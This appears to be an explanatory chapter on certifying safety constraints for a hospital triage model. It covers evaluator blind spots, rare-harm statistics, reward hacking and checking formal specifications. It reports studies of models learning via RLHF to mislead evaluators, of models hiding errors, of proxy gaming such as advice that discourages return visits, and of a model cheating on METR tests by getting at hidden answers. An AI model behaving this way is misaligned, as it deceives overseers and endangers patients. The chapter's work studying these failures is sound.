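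Past data can show whether return visits predict deaths, but they can't establish that a new model affects deaths only through return visits. Several earlier changes in discharge policy would give better evidence if return visits and deaths moved together each time. The safety lead could also certify the model provisionally on return visits, repeat the certification on one-year deaths when those records are complete, and withdraw the model if it fails.

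### Harms the evaluator cannot see

Some constraints rely on people's judgments, and people can judge only what they see. Most theory about RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when they don't. In its simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When the evaluator sees no error, either the assistant left the system untouched or it hid the error from a failed installation.

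Suppose an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −1, and an evaluator who sees no error thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is untouched. The evaluator then gives a failed installation −1 if the error is visible and −0.2 if it is hidden. Training on these scores rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, RLHF favors the system that looks best to the evaluator. When that system is not actually the best, it must make the evaluator overrate it more than the best system would ("deceptive inflation"), give up real value to avoid being underrated ("overjustification"), or both. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it fills the screen with needless logs to prove that it did its work. An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves would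 not be fooled, but would also have little need for a test.

The designer can build the evaluator's limited view into the algorithm, which improved results in small experiments. But Lang and colleagues show that even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, feedback sometimes leaves the evaluator's values so ambiguous that the system could still perform arbitrarily badly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect with real evaluators. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Nothing in the training instructed the models to mislead anyone. The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models, and the programming model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests. Then 35 people had three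 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators judged output from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

| | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
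| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The programs' evaluators tried no less hard after RLHF, taking slightly longer and writing slightly more tests, but the wrong programs had become harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests evaluators write. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the one written before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

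Training can lower s, the share of real harms that the records catch. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after. Assuming no false alarms, a constraint that limited the answers marked as wrong to 2% would allow a real error rate of about 3.4% before training and 5.7% after. Measuring s before RLHF would therefore give the wrong correction for the trained model. So if the safety lead has people read discharge advice in the safety test, she has to measure how much they miss on the candidate's own answers.

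To estimate s, the share of dangerous answers that ordinary readers catch, specialists with the full medical records and no time limit could check a sample of answers. If the readers had caught 180 of the 300 dangerous answers the specialists found, s would be about 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.66. This is expensive, because if 2% of answers are dangerous, the specialists have to read about 15,000 to find 300. The readers also need information that doesn't come from the model. If they check the advice against a summary that the same model wrote, they can't notice a blood thinner that the summary leaves out.

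Another option is to ask people to judge advice later, when they know more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF goes wrong partly because people rate advice by how they expect it to turn out, and the advice can influence that expectation. They showed evaluators a plausible simulated outcome before asking for a rating, and models trained on these ratings were better aligned with users than models trained by ordinary RLHF. A hospital could ask patients to rate advice a month after discharge, but the ratings would miss patients who had died or moved away.

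If the system can write to the records from which the algorithm computes g, even a large sample may be worthless, so the algorithm should compute g from records that the system cannot change.

### Harms that have not happened yet

The rarest harms may not appear in any test of reasonable size. If a harm occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

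p ≈ 3/n.

So n trials without harm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality, which the triage example used, is much weaker for rare events:

| Limit on the rate | Harm-free trials needed, rule of three | Time at 100 patients a day | Harm-free trials needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 3 days | about 15,000 |
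| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 30 days | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 82 years | about 1.5 trillion |

A single harm in the sample raises the 3 million to about 4.7 million.

The t-test has the opposite problem. If no patient in the sample comes to harm, the scores don't vary and the margin is zero, so the candidate passes no matter how small the sample is. Suppose a model harms 1 patient in 100 and the limit is 1 in a million. In a test with 100 patients, there is a 37% chance that none comes to harm. In that case, the t-test would certify a model whose harm rate is 10,000 times the limit. Anyone who writes a constraint on a rare harm should check which bound the algorithm uses.

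Tests of language models are also small compared with their use. Even if none of the 4,000 prompts in Chittepu and colleagues' safety test had drawn a dangerous response, this would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,300. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still give hundreds of dangerous responses daily.

Researchers can often calculate how likely a language model is to give a particular response without waiting for it to appear, which can reveal risks that counting failures would miss. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous response, and all other prompts are safe. The overall rate is one in a million, so finding a failure by sampling would take around a million responses. But a sample of about 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one risky prompt, and calculating the probability of the dangerous response for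 each prompt would reveal the danger.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend this idea to prompts that nobody has tested. They calculate the probability of a harmful behavior for each prompt in a sample, observe how the largest probabilities grow with sample size, and extrapolate. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The extrapolation assumes that the most dangerous prompts follow a regular statistical pattern. It also assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, which is false when users search for failures.

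Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling on small models. They drew more of the inputs that were likely to produce a chosen output, then corrected for the oversampling. This gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, but it requires an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for the patients or users of a real system. These forecasts are therefore useful warnings, but they support a certificate less well than a simple count of trials.

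The safety lead can also break a rare harm into more common steps. Suppose a patient dies only if the model wrongly sends them home and the nurse who reviews the decision misses the mistake. If each step fails at most once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both happen at most once in a million. She could test each limit with about 3,700 failure-free cases, splitting δ = 0.05 between the two tests. But the failures are probably not independent, because symptoms that mislead the model may also mislead the nurse. If the nurse misses 1 in 10 of the model's mistakes, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated limit. To measure how often nurses miss the model's mistakes, she would have to test them on those mistakes.

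For the worst harms, it may be better to forbid the decision that leads to them. The safety lead could require that the model never send home a patient with chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. A few lines of code can enforce this for every patient without estimating a rate. But the rule would protect only the patients it describes, and some heart attacks cause no chest pain.

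## Testing whether the constraint can be gamed

Even when a constraint names the right harm and is tested on plenty of data, the algorithm may find a system that satisfies the measure while defeating its purpose. Suppose the triage model also writes the advice that patients take home. The hospital tries two candidates on 40,000 new patients each, because old records can't show how patients react to new advice. Candidate A improves care by judging more accurately who can safely go home. Candidate B sends far more patients home and words its advice in a way that discourages them from coming back. The hospital records harm only when a patient returns, so most of the harm under B goes unrecorded.

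| | Needless admissions avoided per 10,000 patients | Real harm | Recorded harm | Upper limit on recorded harm | Safety test, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% | Pass |
| Candidate B | 5,000 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1.6% | Pass |

B does better on the objective and has less recorded harm, so the algorithm would select it and return it with a certificate. Nobody has to intend this, because advice that keeps patients away lowers recorded harm, and a search for low recorded harm will favor it.

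### Why held-out data miss gaming

Held-out data protect against luck. A candidate with a recorded harm rate of 1.3% in the training data but an underlying rate of 2.5% would pass a test on 40,000 fresh patients less than once in 10,000 tries. Candidate B's underlying rate of recorded harm is 1.0%, so a test on fresh patients will also show a low rate.

More data even help B. Its upper limit would be 2.2% with 10,000 patients, which is too high to pass, but would fall to 1.1% with a million.

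The regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues use the form of the safety test to predict which candidates will pass when selecting one. This avoids wasting the test on a candidate that is very unlikely to pass, but it favors anything that lowers g, including hiding harm. A small test increases the advantage of hiding harm, because fewer candidates can pass without doing so. With 10,000 patients, a candidate needs a sample rate below about 0.78% to pass, compared with 1.39% for 40,000.

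A much smaller sample exposes B if it measures harm without depending on patients coming back. Suppose nurses follow up 500 patients drawn at random from everyone B assessed, counting those it admitted as zero harm, and find that 25 came to harm. The harm rate is 5%, with a 95% lower bound of about 3.5%, well above the 2% limit. This follow-up sample is 80 times smaller than the one in the safety test.

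### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They consider a set of possible systems, which they call policies, and two ways of scoring them: the true reward and a proxy. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies that the scores rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

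where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each score. Candidates A and B fit this definition, since B looks better on recorded harm and is worse on real harm.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. For example, a policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better for the owner.

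Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set of policies includes all those that may act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Restricting the set to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't change this. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but recognizing one requires knowing the true reward. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the possible policies or the optimization.

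They also concede that the definition is strict. It counts a pair as hackable even when the disagreement involves a policy that no training process would find, and hackability doesn't guarantee that hacking will happen. The definition also requires more than a constraint needs. The safety lead needs every model that the algorithm could return with g ≤ 0 to have an acceptable level of real harm, but she doesn't need g to rank all models correctly. The constraint can still work if g confuses two safe models, but not if it lets B through.

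People choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under ordinary behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore calls a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some existing "base policy", such as the doctors' current practice. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a system optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, average speed tracks commute times when people drive normally. A system that controlled some of the cars and maximized average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

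The correlation breaks because the optimized system reaches situations that were rare before. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new system departs from it. (χ² is zero if nothing changes, and it grows quickly if the new system often reaches situations that the old one rarely did.) With gains measured in standard deviations,

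true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

In the triage example, suppose 2% of the doctors' patients come to harm and the records catch 80% of it. The correlation between real and recorded harm is then about 0.89. Under candidate B, unrecorded harm rises from 0.4% of patients to 4%, which makes χ² about 0.33. The bound therefore allows real harm of up to about 5.3%, and real harm under B is 5.0%. So even a high correlation under the doctors does not rule out real harm rising from 2% to 5% under B.

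### Whether a limit invites less gaming than an objective

Supporters of constraints can reply that this theory concerns scores that a system maximizes. Every improvement in the proxy counts as a gain for such a system, so it keeps optimizing until it reaches something extreme. A constraint only has to be met, so lowering g further once it is at or below zero brings no benefit, and the algorithm is less likely to exploit flaws in the constraint.

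Several methods build on this idea. Pandit and colleagues use a penalty that applies only while the average cost is above its limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a training method, developed by other researchers, that raises a reward only up to a critical value. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to reward maximization. Marklund and colleagues, who warn of catastrophe from very capable agents, offer theoretical support by proving that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount yields valuable results.

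Whether the reply works for the hospital depends on whether the limit binds, meaning that it stops the algorithm from scoring better on the objective. If only 2,000 admissions per 10,000 patients are needless, candidate A already avoids all of them with recorded harm of 1.2%, so discouraging return visits would not improve its score.

If 5,000 admissions are needless, however, an honest model that avoided 3,000 of them might have recorded harm of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.4%, and would fail the safety test. To avoid more admissions, the algorithm has to lower recorded harm, and the objective rewards anything that does so. Hiding harm lets candidate B avoid 3,000 admissions. Under standard conditions, a binding constraint has the same effect as a penalty with some positive weight, while a constraint that doesn't bind has a weight of zero. Anyone who uses a binding constraint is therefore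 optimizing against the measure, even if it isn't in the objective.

Most limits probably bind, because people mostly write a constraint when they expect the objective to cause harm without it. The regression algorithms in the 2019 report also drifted toward the largest permitted gap when they had plenty of data. A stricter limit increases the reward for gaming, so the safety lead can't compensate for a weak measure by tightening the limit. She can check whether her limit binds by training one model without the constraint and measuring its recorded harm. If that harm is well under 2%, gaming is a minor worry.

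Laidlaw and colleagues dismiss constrained reinforcement learning because it "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. The criticism is roughly right when the constraint binds but too strong when it doesn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a system can also satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. For example, if the hospital counts every admission that ends within a day as needless, the model will score well by sending home patients who needed one night of observation. Some of them will be frightened or in pain at home without being counted as harmed.

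Whether a constraint can be gamed also depends on what it measures. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly. The rule against sending home a patient with chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing concerns an action, so changes to the records after discharge can't affect it. The rule stays safe from gaming as long as the model doesn't also decide what the chart says about chest pain.

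### Evidence from trained systems

*Overoptimization* is the point at which pushing a proxy higher starts to make the real result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and optimized language models to score well on the proxies.

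They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized system has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction and not a curve drawn through known points.

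Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the decline. Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments should also help, though each added round helps less. Under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining during reinforcement learning add β × d × ln k to the final score, so a hundred rounds add only twice as much as ten.

They suggest that most of the decline comes from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They expected a separate failure, active manipulation of the proxy, to require more capable models than theirs, and they warned against extrapolating their formulas to such models.

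*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same rise and fall outside language models, across a wide range of simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues also describe experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. To keep optimization within safe limits, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that the permitted distance from the starting system should depend on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. By the same logic, a hospital with few checked cases should allow its model to change little.

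Cost models have a similar weakness. According to Pandit and colleagues, the cost model from *Safe RLHF* reacts to alarming words and can let through a harmful response that avoids them. A language model trained to lower that score could learn to change its vocabulary more than its content, and a safety test that used the same cost model would not detect this.

By 2026, manipulation by the system under test had become a practical problem in measuring what models can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected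 rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In some cases it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
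| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The largest is more than 20 times the smallest, so the scoring rule mattered more than the sampling error within the standard method. The table also covers only the cheating that METR detected, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. This was a test of capability, and the model faced no Seldonian constraint. It still shows that a certificate can depend on whether a pass obtained by a trick counts as a pass, which the user may not have decided in advance. Before she sees any results, the safety lead should write down that it doesn't count.

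Formal verification has the same problem, even though it has no sampling error. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it for every input, and a proof checker will correctly accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI system that writes code and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts has an incentive to find such gaps, and it may find less obvious ones. A person reading the specification might notice the missing requirement, but could also overlook it.

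A constraint can fully close the gap between a proxy and the real goal when its author knows every way to game the proxy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a simulated room of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. A simple sensor counts the squares that look clean. The agent can carry dirt to the bin, which is the real goal, or cover it with a rug, which makes the square look clean to the sensor. An agent trained only on the sensor's count covered two patches and delivered no dirt to the bin.

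Osei then added a cost for covering dirt and for still holding undelivered dirt at the end. In this small world those are the only two ways to please the sensor without doing the job, so

sensor gain = dirt delivered + cost.

If a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the agent must deliver at least the sensor gain minus K. The experiment applied the cost as a penalty, not a hard limit. The agent trained with it delivered two of the four patches and covered none, but ended its final run still holding an undelivered patch, so it still used one of the two tricks. The result comes from a single layout, and training included demonstrations of honest cleaning. The formula is exact only because Osei designed the room and could list every way to cheat, whereas a safety lead has no such list for patients, nurses and records.

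### A procedure for testing the constraint

Before she relies on the certificate, the safety lead can look for the worst system that her constraint would allow. A simulation gives her access to something she lacks in the hospital, the real harm h. She can therefore reverse the usual problem and have an algorithm

maximize h subject to g ≤ 0.

If the worst model it finds has real harm of 1.8%, the constraint worked in the simulation. If it finds something like candidate B, she has learned about the gap without harming anyone. She could then count patients who can't be reached as harmed, or stop the model from writing discharge advice. The second option limits the possible policies, as Skalse and colleagues recommend.

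Someone without the means to run such a search can do a simpler test. Before training anything, Osei wrote one policy by hand that cleaned honestly and another that only hid dirt, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The average sensor score was 23.9 for the honest policy and 24.0 for the other, while the real deliveries were 3.6 and 0. A safety lead can get much of the benefit of a search by asking a colleague to invent the most dishonest model that would pass, then scoring it with g.

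The search can find only tricks that the simulation makes possible. In a simulator where patients return whenever they fall ill, advice has no effect on returns and candidate B can't arise. Finding no tricks is therefore weak evidence that the measure is sound, but finding one shows that either the measure or the simulator is flawed.

She also needs a second measure that plays no part in training, such as telephone follow-up or registered deaths. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the decline showed up in the gold model's scores because nothing was optimizing against that model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises developers not to rely on a high reward-model score alone, but to also evaluate the finished system with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts.

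Keeping the follow-up results out of the algorithm isn't enough if people feed them back in by hand. A hospital that rejects a candidate, adjusts a setting and tries again is selecting for candidates that pass the follow-up, and eventually one will pass by chance. When the follow-up shows that a model gamed the constraint, it is better to work out how and rewrite g.

As with any estimate of unrecorded harm, the follow-up needs a random sample of the candidate's own patients. With 500 patients, 16 or more cases of harm put the 95% lower bound above 2%. A candidate with real harm of 5% will produce that many about 98% of the time, but a candidate with real harm of 3% will do so only about 43% of the time. A sample of 500 can also fail to show that harm is below 2%. If 8 of the 500 had come to harm, a rate of 1.6%, the upper bound would still be about 2.9%. A small follow-up can therefore expose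 gross gaming, but detecting moderate gaming takes thousands of calls. Patients who don't answer are also a problem, since they may be the ones who did worst.

If a machine does part of the auditing, it needs checking against the right failures. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe a trap that appears as a system improves. Suppose discharge advice is acceptable only if it names the right medicines and the patient can understand it, and an automated checker covers the medicines. At first, most of the unacceptable advice contains a medicine error. Once the model has learned the medicines, almost all the remaining bad advice is merely unclear. An auditor who compares the checker's scores with overall verdicts will then think it has stopped working. For a perfect checker, the chance that it scores a random acceptable output above a random unacceptable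 one is

1 − q/2,

where q is the share of unacceptable outputs that get the medicines right. At q = 0.16 this is 0.92, and at q = 0.96 it is 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

Cieślak and Łubiński saw the same fall on school mathematics problems. As the model's success rate doubled, the score of a checker for answer format dropped from 0.92 to 0.51, although the checker still recognized format errors almost perfectly. Retraining the checker on the model's latest outputs is a poor fix because they contain few examples of the error it is supposed to catch. In an experiment with heart-tracing data, retraining on overall verdicts about such outputs made the checker worse and led to more violated constraints. The remedy is to test the checker on the specific error it covers and to keep old examples of that error. The hospital could store a few hundred pieces of advice with known medicine errors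 and test the checker on them at every audit.

Finally, the safety lead can limit how far the model departs from current practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. They compared keeping the trained system's individual doses close to the base policy's with keeping the resulting situations close, including the patient's blood sugar.

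| Training method | True reward, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit on departure | −599.0 |
| Proxy, staying close in individual doses | −74.8 |
| Proxy, staying close in doses and resulting situations | −47.6 |
| True reward itself | −43.4 |

The individual doses were a poor guide because giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change but eventually leaves blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Both middle rows use the penalty weight that turned out best on the true reward, which a real user wouldn't know, so they show the method's best case.

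Under the bound from the same work, the hospital would have to keep χ² at or below about 0.005 to guarantee that real harm rises by at most half a percentage point, assuming r = 0.89, as before, and recorded harm no higher than under the doctors. Candidate B's value was about 65 times that. If the doctors sent each patient home with probability one half, a model within this limit could move that probability by only about 3.5 percentage points. If the model makes a decision that the doctors never make, χ² is infinite and the bound sets no limit on real harm.

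A limit on departure also has to cover everything the model controls. The earlier limit, which lets the model disagree with the doctors on at most 5% of patients, counts only the decision to admit or send home. A model could copy all those decisions and still discourage return visits through its advice. Even a limit on wording could be gamed, since Gao and colleagues point out that very small but well-targeted changes can substantially alter a system's behavior while using little of a KL budget. One sentence telling patients that feeling worse is normal would be such a change.

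## Getting help to write and check the constraint

So far the safety lead has written every constraint and looked for its flaws herself. A designer can give her an easier way to state what she means. Software can infer a constraint from what doctors do or translate a sentence into one, and other people can check the result.

### Four ways to state a limit

The framework lets the designer choose the interface. Thomas and colleagues used typed equations and labeled records, but later interfaces could accept text, speech, a conversation or demonstrations, according to UMass Amherst.

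| How the user states the limit | What she has to know | A mistake it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Typing an equation | What each error rate is a share of | Limiting the wrong rate, or a gap in only one direction |
| Labeling past records | What harm looks like in a record | Treating mild and severe harm alike |
| Demonstrating good decisions | How to make them | Turning a habit into a rule |
| Writing in ordinary language | What she wants, in words | Accepting a translation that changes the meaning |

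UMass Amherst gives |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1 as an example equation. FN is the false negative rate, which in triage would be the share of patients needing admission whom the model sends home. If the safety lead forgets the absolute value bars, a model that misses 5% of the men who need admission and 45% of the women scores −0.4 and passes.

She could also confuse the rate among all patients with the rate among patients who need admission. Her original limit was 2% of all patients. If 20% of patients need admission and she types FN ≤ 0.02, the limit becomes 0.4% of all patients, five times as strict as she intended. She would probably notice this mistake because the algorithm would keep returning No Solution Found, whereas with the missing bars it would return a certificate.

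Users can label examples instead of writing equations. In the insulin study's interface, the user looks at a day's blood sugar readings and marks whether they contain undesirable behavior. The algorithm then limits how often marked days occur, compared with current practice. With yes-or-no labels, a brief dip counts as much as a coma, so a user who cares about severity has to give scores instead. At a minute per record, labeling the 40,000 patients in the triage test by hand would take about 670 hours. A hospital would probably label them automatically by diagnosis code, which would still require someone to write the rule that picks the codes.

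### Inferring limits from behavior

Doctors follow many rules they have never written down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from behavior. It assumes the objective is known and looks for limits that would explain why people pursuing it passed up options that score better.

For example, a hospital's doctors might send home 60% of borderline patients, but none of the 20 who live alone. If living alone made no difference, the chance of keeping all 20 in hospital would be 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. A rule against sending such patients home explains the data far better, so the algorithm would propose it. This helps with completeness, since patients who live alone are the sort of case the safety lead might forget.

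But the same data fit other rules. If all 20 patients were also over 80, the doctors may have been reacting to age. They may have been following a habit that protects nobody, or respecting the patients' wishes, which the assumed objective omits. If the doctors treat one group of patients worse without good reason, the algorithm can turn that bias into a constraint. Demonstrations also give little evidence about options that doctors never considered. Perhaps no doctor has ever written discharge advice that discourages return visits, but this doesn't show whether doctors would object to it.

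Someone therefore has to review what the algorithm infers, and the form of the result affects how easy that is. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) expresses what it learns from demonstrations in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. Supporters of such languages often claim that people can read and check statements written in them.

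### Writing a rule in logic

A limit on a rate, such as the 2% limit, doesn't need temporal logic. A rule about what must happen after something else does. LTL has four main operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x always holds |
| F(x) | x holds at least once, now or later |
| X(x) | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | y eventually holds, and x holds until then |

The rule "whenever a patient has chest pain, a doctor sees them then or later" becomes G(pain → F(doctor)).

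Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people write and read such formulas. They began the project after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the somewhat LTL-aware audience spotted it. After a first round with 90 students to find good questions, they surveyed three more groups:

| Group | Wrong when writing a formula from English | Wrong when explaining a formula in English |
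|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had used or studied LTL, and 22 worked in formal methods, the field that uses such logics to verify systems.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). Without it, the chest pain rule becomes pain → F(doctor), which applies only to the first moment. A patient who arrives without chest pain and develops it an hour later satisfies this formula even if no doctor ever comes. When reading formulas, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 misunderstood "until", thinking that "monitored until a doctor comes" would still hold if the monitoring went on forever and no doctor came.

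The students answered without software that checks a formula's meaning, which might have caught some of these errors. A later study suggests that such errors aren't specific to one group or course. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave similar questions to 24 people recruited through an expert symposium, mostly about the version of LTL for sequences that end. Their formulas were wrong 34% of the time. Students in two runs of a British course on the subject got 21% and 25% wrong, and American students new to LTL got 66% wrong on a first survey and 63% on a harder second one. The surveys differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the groups. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built teaching software around the common mistakes, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

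A language model could do the translation instead, so that the safety lead never writes a formula. Researchers usually test such a translator by comparing its formulas with reference formulas written by people. A high score means its formulas match theirs, but people make mistakes too, and the sentence may not have expressed what its author meant. Some sentences have no single correct translation. In the 2022 study, the phrase "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that a blue light is on now or later. Some people took it to mean that the light is off and then comes on, which Greenman and colleagues considered reasonable. A hospital rule that a doctor must see patients with chest pain "promptly" is even harder to translate, because the translator has to turn "promptly" into a number of minutes that the safety lead never chose.

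### Checking a finished specification

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can judge a specification someone else wrote. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical values and time windows to the operators above. The 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. The safety lead faces a similar question, whether every model that satisfies g would be acceptable.

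Each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid, was impossible for any plan to satisfy, or allowed blue to lose. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who called every specification valid would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned toward approving specifications. They usually judged valid ones correctly but were usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. A safety lead could make the same mistake by imagining a triage model that meets her 2% limit as she intended, but not one that meets it by discouraging return visits.

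Participants saw specifications as formulas, decision trees, or English text with the symbols written out, and the format varied from question to question. Many preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

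The puzzles were unfamiliar, and the participants earned money for right answers but faced no penalty for wrong ones. Someone responsible for patients might be more careful. But the game had exact rules and a clear definition of winning, which a hospital doesn't have.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. They divided 55 participants into three groups and had each participant judge ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The other two also had to support each answer by drawing routes for the blue player. An answer of "invalid" required one losing route that the specification allowed, and an answer of "valid" required three winning ones. Software told one of these two groups whether its routes satisfied the specification.

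Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups didn't differ significantly. This isn't directly comparable with 45%, because random guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time. The scoring may have hidden some benefit of the feedback. Participants who got feedback could give up after three failed attempts to draw a route, and Hurley and colleagues then counted their guess as wrong even if it was right.

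### Whether the burden shrinks or moves

How much a human check improves a translated constraint depends on how often the checker approves wrong translations. The rates below are invented, but the first checker has a bias like the one Siu and colleagues found. The last column is

(wrong and approved) ÷ (all approved).

| Translations that are wrong | Checker approves correct ones | Checker approves wrong ones | Approved translations that are wrong |
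|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 47% | 80% | 60% | 39.9% |
| 47% | 95% | 20% | 15.7% |

The biased checker reduces the error rate from 10% to 7.7%, but the approval may make everyone trust the constraint much more than that improvement justifies. The better translator helps both checkers, so the aid does save work and prevent mistakes. People still have to notice faults in a constraint that looks right, which they do badly.

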